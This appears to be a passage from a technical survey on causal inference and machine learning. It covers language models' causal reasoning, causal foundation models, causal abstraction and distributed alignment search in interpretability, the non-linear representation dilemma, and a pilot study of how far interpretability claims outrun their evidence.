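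Language models trained only to predict text can answer many questions about interventions, even though observations do not in general settle such questions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this is possible because people write down causes and the results of experiments as well as events. In the first section's drug example, hospital records make the drug look beneficial. But if a medical article reports that 25% of patients survive when everyone takes the drug and 40% when nobody does, a model can learn to repeat the right answer without inferring anything from the records.

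Zečević and colleagues described this with a "meta" SCM, whose variables stand for causal facts about some other system. They conjectured that language models answer causal questions correctly only when such facts correlate in their training text, and that the models merely repeat them. The models they tested in 2023 did not do even this reliably.

The origin of this knowledge is no longer very puzzling, but it is still unclear whether a model can apply it to a problem that no text has solved. Vashishtha and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2025) by training a small network from scratch on written examples of one rule, that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The examples used short chains, but the network also gave correct answers for longer chains and for graphs with branches. It could not have memorised those answers,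 so text can teach a causal rule as well as causal facts.

Tests of large models in 2025 were less encouraging. For *CounterBench*, Chen and colleagues wrote 1,000 counterfactual questions with formal rules and invented names, so that memorised facts would not help. Most models scored close to chance. *Executable Counterfactuals* used computer programs in which a model had to infer a hidden value from an output, change an input and work out the new result. Leading models, such as o4-mini, were 25–40% less accurate on these problems than on similar ones without a hidden value to infer. Reinforcement learning on such programs also improved smaller models' answers to mathematical word problems, but training them to imitate a stronger model's solutions made those answers worse.

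These scores are dated because models have since become much better at formal reasoning. The improvement from training already counts against the view that language models can only recite. But all these problems state the causal structure or the rules. To answer a doctor's question about a drug that nobody has written about, a model would need data and assumptions, however well it reasons.

### Networks trained on simulated causal models

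Causal foundation models are meant to estimate a treatment's effect directly from a table of data. They are tiny next to a language model, with 3 to 20 million parameters in the first three. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe how developers train them on simulations:

1. Draw a random SCM and choose which of its variables are the treatment, the outcome and the covariates (people's other recorded characteristics).
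2. Generate a table of observational records from it.
3. Intervene on the treatment, do(T = t), and compute the outcomes.
4. Show the network the observational table, ask it for an outcome under the intervention, and adjust its weights according to its error.

One version of the training loss is

−log q( μₜ(x) | x, t, D ),

where D is the table and μₜ(x) is the true average outcome for people with covariates x if they receive treatment t. The network's output, q, is a probability distribution over possible values of μₜ(x). If the drug example came up in training, the table would list each patient's resistance, treatment and survival, and the network would have to work out that resistant patients all survive on the drug and that the others all die. The next example would have a different graph and different numbers. Developers need simulations because real records never show what would have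 happened to the same person under another treatment.

After training, the weights stay fixed. An analyst gives the network a new table and a question about a person or a group, and the network produces an answer in one pass, much as a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

Stith and colleagues compared three of these networks with standard estimators on data derived from a well-known study of job training. The people's characteristics are real, but a simulator generated the outcomes, so the true effects are known. One version of the data has 16,177 people and the other has 2,675.

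| Method | Error in individual effects (thousands of dollars) | Error in average effect | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 9.0 and 14.0 | 17% and 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 12.0 and 20.2 | 88% and 89% | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 12.3 and 22.3 | 94% and 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner (separate models for treated and untreated people) | 9.0 and 13.7 | 28% and 4% | 30 minutes |
| Inverse probability weighting | – | 15% and 8% | – |

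CausalPFN roughly matched the T-learner on individual effects and ran in about a hundredth of the time. Stith and colleagues call the other two networks competitive as well, but note that both shrink their estimates towards zero. "Competitive" is a generous description, because a method that always estimated zero effect would have an error of 100% in the average effect.

Another approach is to use a pretrained network only for the predictions inside a standard estimator. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* with TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict missing entries in simulated tables. For each person, the estimator needs predictions of the chance of receiving the treatment and the expected outcome with and without it. In simulations with 1,200 people and complicated confounding, the effect estimated with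 TabPFN was off by 6% on average, and 93% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The best conventional combination of models was off by 12%, and 69% of its intervals contained the true value. Ordinary regression was off by 30%, and only 5% of its intervals contained the true value.

With only 200 people, TabPFN did badly when it made predictions for the same people whose data it had been given, because it had in effect memorised who received the treatment. Even with simple confounding, only 66% of its intervals were correct. Predicting for each person from other people's data raised that share by 27.5 percentage points. Good prediction therefore improves causal estimates, provided that the researcher has recorded the right covariates. Weckstein and colleagues ensured that every simulation met this condition, and the job-training benchmark also guarantees it.

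### Why pretraining cannot identify an effect

As the first section noted, if the hospital's table omits resistance, the records also fit a model in which the drug helps. Call the original model A, where the drug lowers survival from 40% to 25%, and the alternative B, where there is no confounder and the drug raises survival from 32% to 74%. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | records) / P(B | records) = [P(A) / P(B)] · [P(records | A) / P(records | B)] = P(A) / P(B),

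because the records are equally likely under both models. The odds after seeing the data are the same as the odds before, however many patients there are.

A causal foundation model gets those prior odds from its simulations. If A and B were equally common in training and nothing else fitted the records, a perfectly trained network would estimate the effect as +13.5 points, the average of −15 and +42. If the simulations never included hidden confounders, the network would confidently estimate +42, even if the drug is harmful. More simulations of the same kind would only bring the network closer to these estimates.

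Stith and colleagues cite a proof by CausalPFN's developers that the model's estimate converges to the truth as the table grows if and only if the effect is identifiable among the SCMs in its simulations. CausalPFN is trained only on SCMs without hidden confounders, so anyone who uses it also assumes there are none, perhaps without noticing. Do-PFN's simulations include hidden confounders so that it can report greater uncertainty when the data don't determine the effect. CausalFM has separate versions for different sets of assumptions, and the analyst has to choose one. Some newer networks return a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. Others can be given partial knowledge of which variables can influence which, and Stith and colleagues report that this improves accuracy considerably.

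### Fairness, privacy and robustness together

Binkyte and colleagues claim more broadly that causal structure can reconcile goals that usually conflict. In their 2025 paper, they base this claim on published work and report no experiments. The 2026 paper restates each goal as an invariance. A fair model's predictions should not change with a protected attribute such as age, a private model should hardly change when one person's data are added or removed, and a robust model should work equally well in every environment. These requirements conflict with accuracy when developers apply them to every correlation in the data, but a causal graph lets developers apply them only to the paths that matter.

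Binkyte and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects laboratory results, which are a legitimate reason to expect a return. It also affects the type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair proxy for age. Each hospital's equipment leaves artefacts in the data that help prediction only at that hospital. A standard fairness penalty suppresses everything related to age, including the laboratory results. A developer who has the causal graph can instead remove insurance and the artefacts and keep the laboratory results.

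Binkyte and colleagues simulated data from this graph and tested the models on a hospital that was absent from training. The fairness penalty substantially reduced accuracy without making the model more robust. Adding noise to every feature for privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance from the other features. The model based on the graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A model that combined partial causal knowledge with training on many hospitals came second on these measures but did better at the new hospital.

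The simulation illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it. Fairness meant low sensitivity to insurance, and explainability meant the share of the prediction that came from causally justified features, so a model that drops insurance and uses only justified features scores well by definition. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a single SCM for clarity and have not tested how well it generalises. The most informative result may be that partial knowledge worked when combined with varied training data, because developers of large models seldom have a full graph.

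Binkyte and colleagues also cite evidence from outside their simulation. Tople and colleagues (2020) found that it is harder to discover whose data causal models were trained on, and that these models need less added noise for the same protection. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts will remain. For example, a graph can show that age affects returns to hospital through insurance, but people still have to decide whether it is fair to use that path.

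## Matching a simple algorithm to a network's internals

Researchers know the causal graph of a neural network, which is rarely true of a hospital or a labour market. The variables are the activations, the parents of each activation are the activations that feed into it, and the weights determine the mechanisms. But one layer of a mid-sized language model computes thousands of numbers for every word, so the graph is too large for anyone to read an explanation from it. Causal abstraction is a way to state precisely and then test the claim that a much smaller algorithm describes the same computation.

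### When an algorithm describes a network

In a task called PriceTag, a language model has to answer whether an item's price lies between two bounds. One algorithm that solves it has two inner variables:

L := (lower bound < price),  U := (price < upper bound),  answer := L and U.

With bounds of 5 and 10 and a price of 7, both variables are true and the answer is yes. Raising the bounds to 8 and 12 at the same price makes L false, so the answer becomes no.

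A model that always answers correctly may still use a different algorithm from the proposed one. For example, it could find the midpoint of the two bounds and check whether the price is within half the bracket's width of that midpoint. The two algorithms give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so testing the model on those inputs can't show which one it uses. Their answers can differ once somebody changes an internal variable.

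An interchange intervention makes that change by activation patching. A researcher copies the activations thought to hold L from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, then lets the network finish the computation. If the network uses L as the algorithm does, its new answer should match the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Each input in the table consists of a lower bound, an upper bound and a price.

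| Base input | Source input | Variable moved | Algorithm's answer on the base | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10, 7) | (8, 12, 7) | L | Yes | No |
| (5, 10, 7) | (8, 12, 7) | U | Yes | Yes |
| (8, 12, 7) | (5, 6, 7) | L | No | Yes |

In the second row, U is true on both inputs, so the swap should change nothing. The third row is the hardest to pass by accident, because the answer to both inputs is no but the swap should produce a yes. A network that just copied the source's answer would fail.

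Swaps also distinguish the two algorithms. Take (5, 10, 7) as the base and (8, 9, 7) as the source. Moving L from the source into the base should change the answer to no. Moving the midpoint, which is 8.5 in the source, should leave the answer at yes, because 7 is within 2.5 of 8.5.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the formal definition. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations, along with a function τ that translates the activations' values into the variable's values. The algorithm A is a constructive abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention that sets activations I to values i,

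τ( N on x, with I set to i ) = A on τ(x), with τ's translation of that intervention.

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Interchange interventions check this using values that the network produces on real inputs. Perfect agreement is rare, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

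### Finding the variable by gradient descent

Early work on causal abstraction looked for groups of neurons that held one variable each. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other things. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network that computes "and". Relabelled for PriceTag, with L and U equal to 1 when true and 0 when false, its neurons are

h₁ = 0.94·L − 0.34·U  and  h₂ = 0.34·L + 0.94·U,

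and it answers yes when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It is right for all four combinations of L and U.

With (8, 12, 7) as the base and (5, 10, 7) as the source, moving L should turn a no into a yes. The base activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activations are (0.60, 1.28). Moving h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still a no. Moving h₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, also a no. L is held along the direction q = (0.94, 0.34) rather than in either neuron, because 0.94·h₁ + 0.34·h₂ equals L. Moving only the component along q turns the base activations into (0.60, 1.28), whose sum of 1.88 gives a yes.

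Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. The researcher draws many pairs of base and source inputs and uses the algorithm to work out the correct answer after each swap, y_cf.
3. The network runs on both inputs, which gives two lists of d activations at the chosen place, r_base and r_src.
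4. A matrix Q, with k perpendicular rows of length 1, marks out the subspace to swap. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the swap as r_swap = (I − QᵀQ)·r_base + QᵀQ·r_src. The first term keeps everything in the base outside the subspace, and the second brings in the source's values inside it.
5. The network finishes the base run from r_swap, and the loss is the average of −log p(y_cf), where p(y_cf) is the probability it now gives to the correct answer.
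6. Gradient descent adjusts Q to reduce the loss, while the network's weights stay fixed.

For the pair in the first row of the table, y_cf is "no". If the network gives "no" a probability of 0.2 after the swap, the loss is 1.6. If improving Q raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1. To align several variables at once, the researcher gives each variable its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and its own source input.

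### The original results

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality, a task from developmental psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. They trained a network with three hidden layers until it solved the task perfectly, then compared three algorithms that also solve it. The table gives the best IIA across several network and subspace sizes. Guessing would score about 50%.

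| Inner variables of the algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Search over groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 55% | 52% | 50% |

The network therefore seems to compute the two equalities by its first layer and combine them later. A search limited to whole neurons would have missed this. These scores were measured on the same swaps used to train Q, a weakness relevant to the objection below.

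Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters, on the PriceTag task. They added a way to learn the number of dimensions, because trying each of the 4,096 possibilities would take too long. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

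| Algorithm | Inner variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | L | 90% | About 50% |
| Left and right boundary | L and U | 86% | About 50% |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the bounds | 70% | About 60% |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds as one interval | 72% | About 60% |

The scores for the first two algorithms match or slightly exceed Alpaca's own accuracy. They can exceed it when a swap corrects a mistake. Successful alignments needed only 5–10% of the dimensions. The boundary checks appeared at one position shortly after the price, and the model later copied them to the last word before the answer. IIA was 71% on a thousand questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, so the variables were often present even then. Huang and colleagues later used located variables to predict a model's errors.

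A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DAS could miss a variable that the network stores in a very non-linear way, and that researchers can only test algorithms they have thought of.

### Why unrestricted maps match everything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map from activations to variables to be a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) presents DAS with any learnable invertible function in its place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom empties the idea of content. If the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

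- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

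These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for untrained transformers, the usual architecture of language models. The third can fail for models with very large vocabularies, but rarely seems to in practice.

The proof constructs a map for each layer in two stages. The first stage handles activations that occur without any swap in that layer. There are only countably many of these, so the map can give each one a code that shares no coordinate value with any other code. One coordinate is enough to identify the whole input, and the input determines the value of every variable in any algorithm.

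The second stage handles swaps. Suppose the PriceTag base (5, 10, 7) has the code (0.31, 0.46), the source (8, 12, 7) has the code (0.72, 0.15), and the first coordinate is supposed to hold L. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0.72, 0.46). No input produces this code, so the map can still send it to any unused activations. The first coordinate identifies the source, where L is false, and the second identifies the base, where U is true, so the algorithm outputs no. The map therefore sends the code to unused activations from which the rest of the network also outputs no. Such activations are always available, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many swapped codes.

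The same construction works for the midpoint algorithm, except that the map looks up that algorithm's answers. The comparison of prices with bounds is built into the choice of map, and the network only has to output yes or no. Requiring swapped activations to resemble ordinary ones would not prevent this. If the network outputs a clear no for some real question, all activations close enough to that question's also produce a no, and the map can use those.

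On a real computer, the number of possible activations is also finite, so the counting argument does not strictly apply. The theorem also does not guarantee that such a map can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this using a reversible neural network as the map.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With a rotation, IIA fell sharply by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer for both equality-based algorithms, so it no longer indicated where the network computes the equalities. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map gave an IIA of over 80%. For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small,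 because further tests suggested that the activations did contain the object's identity.

The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to name the person who receives an object. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the correct name is Juana. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

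With the non-linear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover these models, because they cannot do the task. But its proof relies on the network's ability to do the task only when nothing is swapped, and the test consists of swaps, where the map can supply the answers. After full training, models of the two larger sizes could do the task and also matched the algorithm. The two smallest sizes still failed at it, and their IIA was lower than before training, perhaps because their activations had become harder for the map to tell apart.

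Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later. The scores for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in another form. But they can always find a match if they allow any map, so finding one is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

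### Several algorithms for one network

Even under a tight restriction, an explanation may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of it. This affects any method that, like DAS, first proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for a match.

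The two-neuron network above shows how this can happen with linear maps. Moving the component along q matches an algorithm that has checked L but has not yet combined it with U. Moving the component along (1, 1) instead gives the sum h₁ + h₂ the source's value, so the network always gives the source's answer. This matches an algorithm that has already computed "L and U" and only has to report it. Both algorithms score 100%, but only the second has combined the two checks by this layer. We know that the network hasn't combined them, because h₁ and h₂ are linear in L and U, but nobody would know this about a large network.

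Some of the ambiguity is harmless. The first two PriceTag algorithms both fit Alpaca, but the first is a less detailed version of the second.

An experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows a more serious case and a partial remedy. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation inside that subspace separated out the identity of the word in the first sentence, with an IIA of 97–98%. The model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. On the hierarchical equality network, the same check gave an IIA of about 51%, which suggests that this network had stored the equality itself. Swaps on the original variable alone could not have revealed this difference.

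### Restricting the map

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised the same problem for physical systems in general. They argued that if carrying out a computation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The theorem shows that requiring causes and effects to match does not rule this out if the translation is unrestricted, although many philosophers expected that it would.

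The paper's case for linear translations is largely empirical. A rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm in the hierarchical equality network, and researchers have found linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, arithmetic and many other things. If a simple linear function can extract some information, later parts of the network can probably extract it easily too. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly.

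That last point is weaker than it seems, because the studies it relies on mostly looked for linear structure. Some smaller networks are also exceptions. Recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence sometimes store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, and no rotation can separate the two. Sutter and colleagues cite further cases from language models, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, and DAS can swap a plane by setting k to 2, so this example counts only against the stricter view that each variable is a single direction.

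A better argument for linear maps is that a rotation can subtract a lower bound from a price, but it cannot turn the difference into a yes or a no. If swaps along a rotated direction change the answer as they would in L, the network itself must have done the comparison, either before that layer or after it. This holds however networks usually store information. It doesn't establish which layer does the comparison, as the two-neuron example shows. It also doesn't rule out chance matches, since Geiger and colleagues found that rotations could raise IIA even on random networks if the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

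Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from a representation already divided into blocks, each of which holds one concept. They find that every causal abstraction built on those blocks survives any invertible change inside a block, linear or not, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. Every other change of coordinates breaks at least one abstraction. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1, and we replace them with Y₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₂ and Y₂ = X₂, where ⊕ gives 1 if its inputs differ. Setting X₁ to 0 now means copying Y₂ into Y₁, so the intervention no longer fixes one variable at a constant.

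Linearity is the wrong criterion by this standard, which allows a non-linear change within one block but rules out a rotation that mixes two blocks, even though the rotation is linear. This is the most principled of the restrictions because it follows from what an intervention has to mean, but it applies only once somebody has found the right blocks. The theorems on causal representation learning can supply them, under assumptions that are hard to check.

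### Charging for complexity

Another reply is to allow any map but penalise complexity. The map in the proof is in effect an enormous lookup table, so almost any sensible penalty would rule it out. The results over the course of training also suggest that a map's complexity is informative, since simpler maps succeeded as the model learned the task.

The complexity of the mapping is hard to measure. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. They proposed several measures, including the length of the probe's shortest description, but Sutter and colleagues note that the debate was never settled. Counting parameters is too crude, because the rotation that Wu and colleagues trained for Alpaca has 16.8 million parameters but can only perform a linear operation.

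Comparing a trained model with a random control network avoids having to decide how heavily to penalise a map's complexity. If a map scores 100% on both, the score isn't evidence of anything training has produced. The eight-layer map fails this test and rotations do much better. But the smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it, so a random network isn't a neutral baseline. Subtracting its score would give these models a negative result, which has no obvious meaning.

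### Testing on new interventions

The remaining reply is to fit the map on some swaps and score it on others. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) evaluates alignments this way. A lookup table cannot pass this test because it has no entry for a new pair of inputs. The requirement also fits the broader causal approach of checking whether a relationship still holds when the setting changes.

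The test gives stronger evidence when its swaps differ more from those used in training. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on held-out sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in training. When they used different names in the training and test sets, the non-linear map failed to generalise and IIA was low. They conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in causal abstraction, but they offer no rule for how different the test has to be.

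Wu and colleagues had run tests of this kind on Alpaca two years earlier. They fitted a rotation for L using only the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, where it scored 94%. Without refitting, it scored 95% on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. For the algorithm with both boundary checks, IIA dropped only slightly, from 86% to 83%, when they put irrelevant text before the question, and it dropped by the same amount when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no.

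Success on new inputs does not fully establish that the network compares prices with bounds. A flexible map might learn to make the comparison itself, and it would then generalise as well as a network that made it. To rule this out, a researcher can train the same kind of map on an untrained network and run the same tests. Wu and colleagues did this with a randomly initialised model of the same design as Alpaca. The best rotation reached an IIA of 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and its IIA fell to 0% in every new setting.

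## What an interpretability experiment can and cannot show

A high score on new swaps supports a claim about one algorithm, one network and one kind of intervention. Interpretability papers often conclude more than that, for instance that a component is "the circuit" for a behaviour or that a model "encodes" a concept. In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues argue that any such claim should come with three things:

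- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, as distinct from the procedure used to estimate it
- the interventions it covers, such as replacing one layer's activations with those from other prompts
- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

A claim can go beyond its evidence in two ways. The evidence may come from a lower rung of Pearl's ladder than the claim requires, or it may come from the right rung but still be consistent with several answers.

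*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses statistics to make a similar case for identifiability. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a scanner and found apparent brain activity, because testing thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests produces some matches by chance.

### Refusal on three rungs

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the framework with a model that refuses some requests. Let h be the model's internal representation at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

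On the first rung, a researcher records h for many prompts and checks whether it predicts refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y).

A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. Suppose an earlier layer detects harmful requests (H = 1), which make up half of all prompts. It passes this information to the probed layer's activation h and triggers the refusal y by a separate route, so h := H and y := H. A probe on h is right every time, and P(y = 1 | h = 1) is 1. But overwriting h has no effect on the output, so P(y = 1 | do(h = 1)) is still 0.5.

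On the second rung, the researcher sets h to a chosen value h̃, lets the network finish, and compares

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y).

A difference in refusal rate shows that intervening on this part of the model changes how often it refuses under the tested conditions. It does not show that this part is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. It also does not show which prompts the model started refusing and which it stopped refusing.

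The third rung concerns a single run. The model received the prompt x₀, had the activations h₀ and gave a harmful answer, y₀. The researcher looks for a value h̃ such that

y_{h←h̃}(x₀) = refusal.

If an experiment finds a change that makes a model refuse a prompt, it shows that the change would have caused a refusal in that run. Concluding that the change would do the same on other prompts requires an account of how the model processes them.

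Joshi and colleagues consider third-rung claims largely unverifiable at present, because patching changes a variable but does not supply the structural model that a counterfactual requires. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since a researcher can rerun the network on x₀ with h̃ and keep everything else the same. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question the conditions under which patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

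### What patching leaves open

Their first case is a patching experiment in which changing a set of components S alters the model's average behaviour:

E[ p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x) ] ≠ E[ p(y | x) ].

This shows that intervening on S is sufficient to change the behaviour. Researchers often then call S "the mechanism", which implies that S is also necessary and that nothing else has the same effect.

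Suppose that either of two components, A and B, can trigger a refusal, so that y := A or B. On a prompt where both are 0, patching A to 1 produces a refusal, but so does patching B, so A is not the only such component. On a prompt where both are 1, deleting A changes nothing, so A is not necessary there. Necessity for a particular prompt x₀ would mean that

y_{h_S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀).

Joshi and colleagues endorse Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, adding the behaviour to runs that lack it and removing it from runs that have it.

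Deletion can mislead too. In some language models, later components compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one. If B stays at 0 unless A is missing, deleting A leaves the refusal in place, even though A alone produced it in the ordinary run. If the researcher holds B at 0 while deleting A, the refusal disappears. Both results are correct, because A is necessary for the refusal only when B can't compensate. A claim of necessity therefore has to state what the researcher held constant.

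### What a low loss leaves open

The second case is a sparse autoencoder with an encoder φ and a decoder ψ, trained on activations a to minimise

E‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁.

A low loss means that the features reconstruct the activations well and that few of them are active at a time. For the features to be the model's concepts, c, they must satisfy φ(a) = P·D·c, which means that they match the concepts up to order and scale. Identifiability theorems aim for this kind of recovery. Many sparse codes can have a similar loss, and the one with the lowest loss need not be the one that recovers the concepts.

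For example, suppose that a third of texts are only in French, a third are only legal documents, and a third are both. Their activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each concept reconstructs them perfectly, with an average penalty of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33. A third feature for "French legal document", pointing along (1, 1) and scaled to length 1 like the others, would represent the last group with a single entry of 1.41, reducing the average penalty to 1.14. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower training loss, even though only two concepts generated the data.

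Researchers score a written description of a feature by how well it predicts when the feature is active. This score is only first-rung evidence, and Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that it can be high even for networks with random weights.

### What control leaves open

In the third case, a researcher adds a steering vector v with strength α and finds that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)) changes with α.

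This shows that v gives some control over the output. The claim that the model represents honesty, or has a refusal variable, also requires that v match a variable the model itself uses to compute its answer.

Adding a vector to a network's activations can change its output even if the network never normally uses that direction. Suppose a network refuses whenever h₁ + h₂ is above 0.5, where h₁ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for others, and h₂ is 0 for every ordinary prompt. Adding the vector (0, 1) to (h₁, h₂) makes the network refuse everything, but h₂ contributes nothing to its refusals without this intervention.

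The name given to a vector also depends on the examples used to find it. If honesty and formality always occur together in those examples, a vector named "honesty" could just as well be named "formality". Joshi and colleagues suggest checking whether the vector still works on other kinds of text, whether it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and whether it fits into a causal abstraction of the computation.

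The task determines how precisely a researcher needs to identify the features. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier needs the features identified only up to an invertible linear transformation, which preserves any straight boundary between the classes. Steering requires identifying the subspace that holds a concept, and editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements.

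### How often claims outrun the evidence

To see how common these gaps are, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. They gave each claim two ratings from 1 to 3, one for the method behind it and one for its wording.

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probes, records of which features are active | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
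| 2. Intervention | Patching, deletion, steering, edits to weights | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

The gap is the claim's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if that is negative. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 had a gap above zero (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, typically patching results described as "the circuit". Another 23 were two rungs too high, such as a probe reported as showing what a model "encodes". Claims outside the abstracts had gaps at almost the same rate, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the pattern. Papers on circuits had the most gaps and applied papers the fewest.

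Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims from a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording, below the threshold of 0.6 that they had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in 53.5% of claims in the main round but 41.9% with the fixed prompt. The confidence interval covers only the choice of papers, so the real uncertainty is considerably larger.

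The results depend heavily on how ordinary words are interpreted. Joshi and colleagues count a hedged claim such as "may encode" as unhedged, because they want to measure what a hurried reader might conclude. If they excuse claims whose gap comes only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the share with a gap falls to 47.0%. Their codebook puts "encodes" on the third rung, but their checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the first. A probing paper that uses the word would therefore have a two-rung gap under the codebook and none under the checklist.

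The sample was not random, and the seven models may share misconceptions because they were trained on similar data. The study still makes it plausible that strong causal wording is common in the field, but it does not show that half the findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against that reading. Several groups have replicated results from one of the papers they use to illustrate exaggerated wording.

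### Probes and sparse autoencoders under shift

Researchers have separately measured whether findings from several methods hold up in new conditions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with standard methods applied directly to the activations. Choosing the method that did best on held-out data meant using the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and gave slightly worse overall results than choosing among the standard methods alone.

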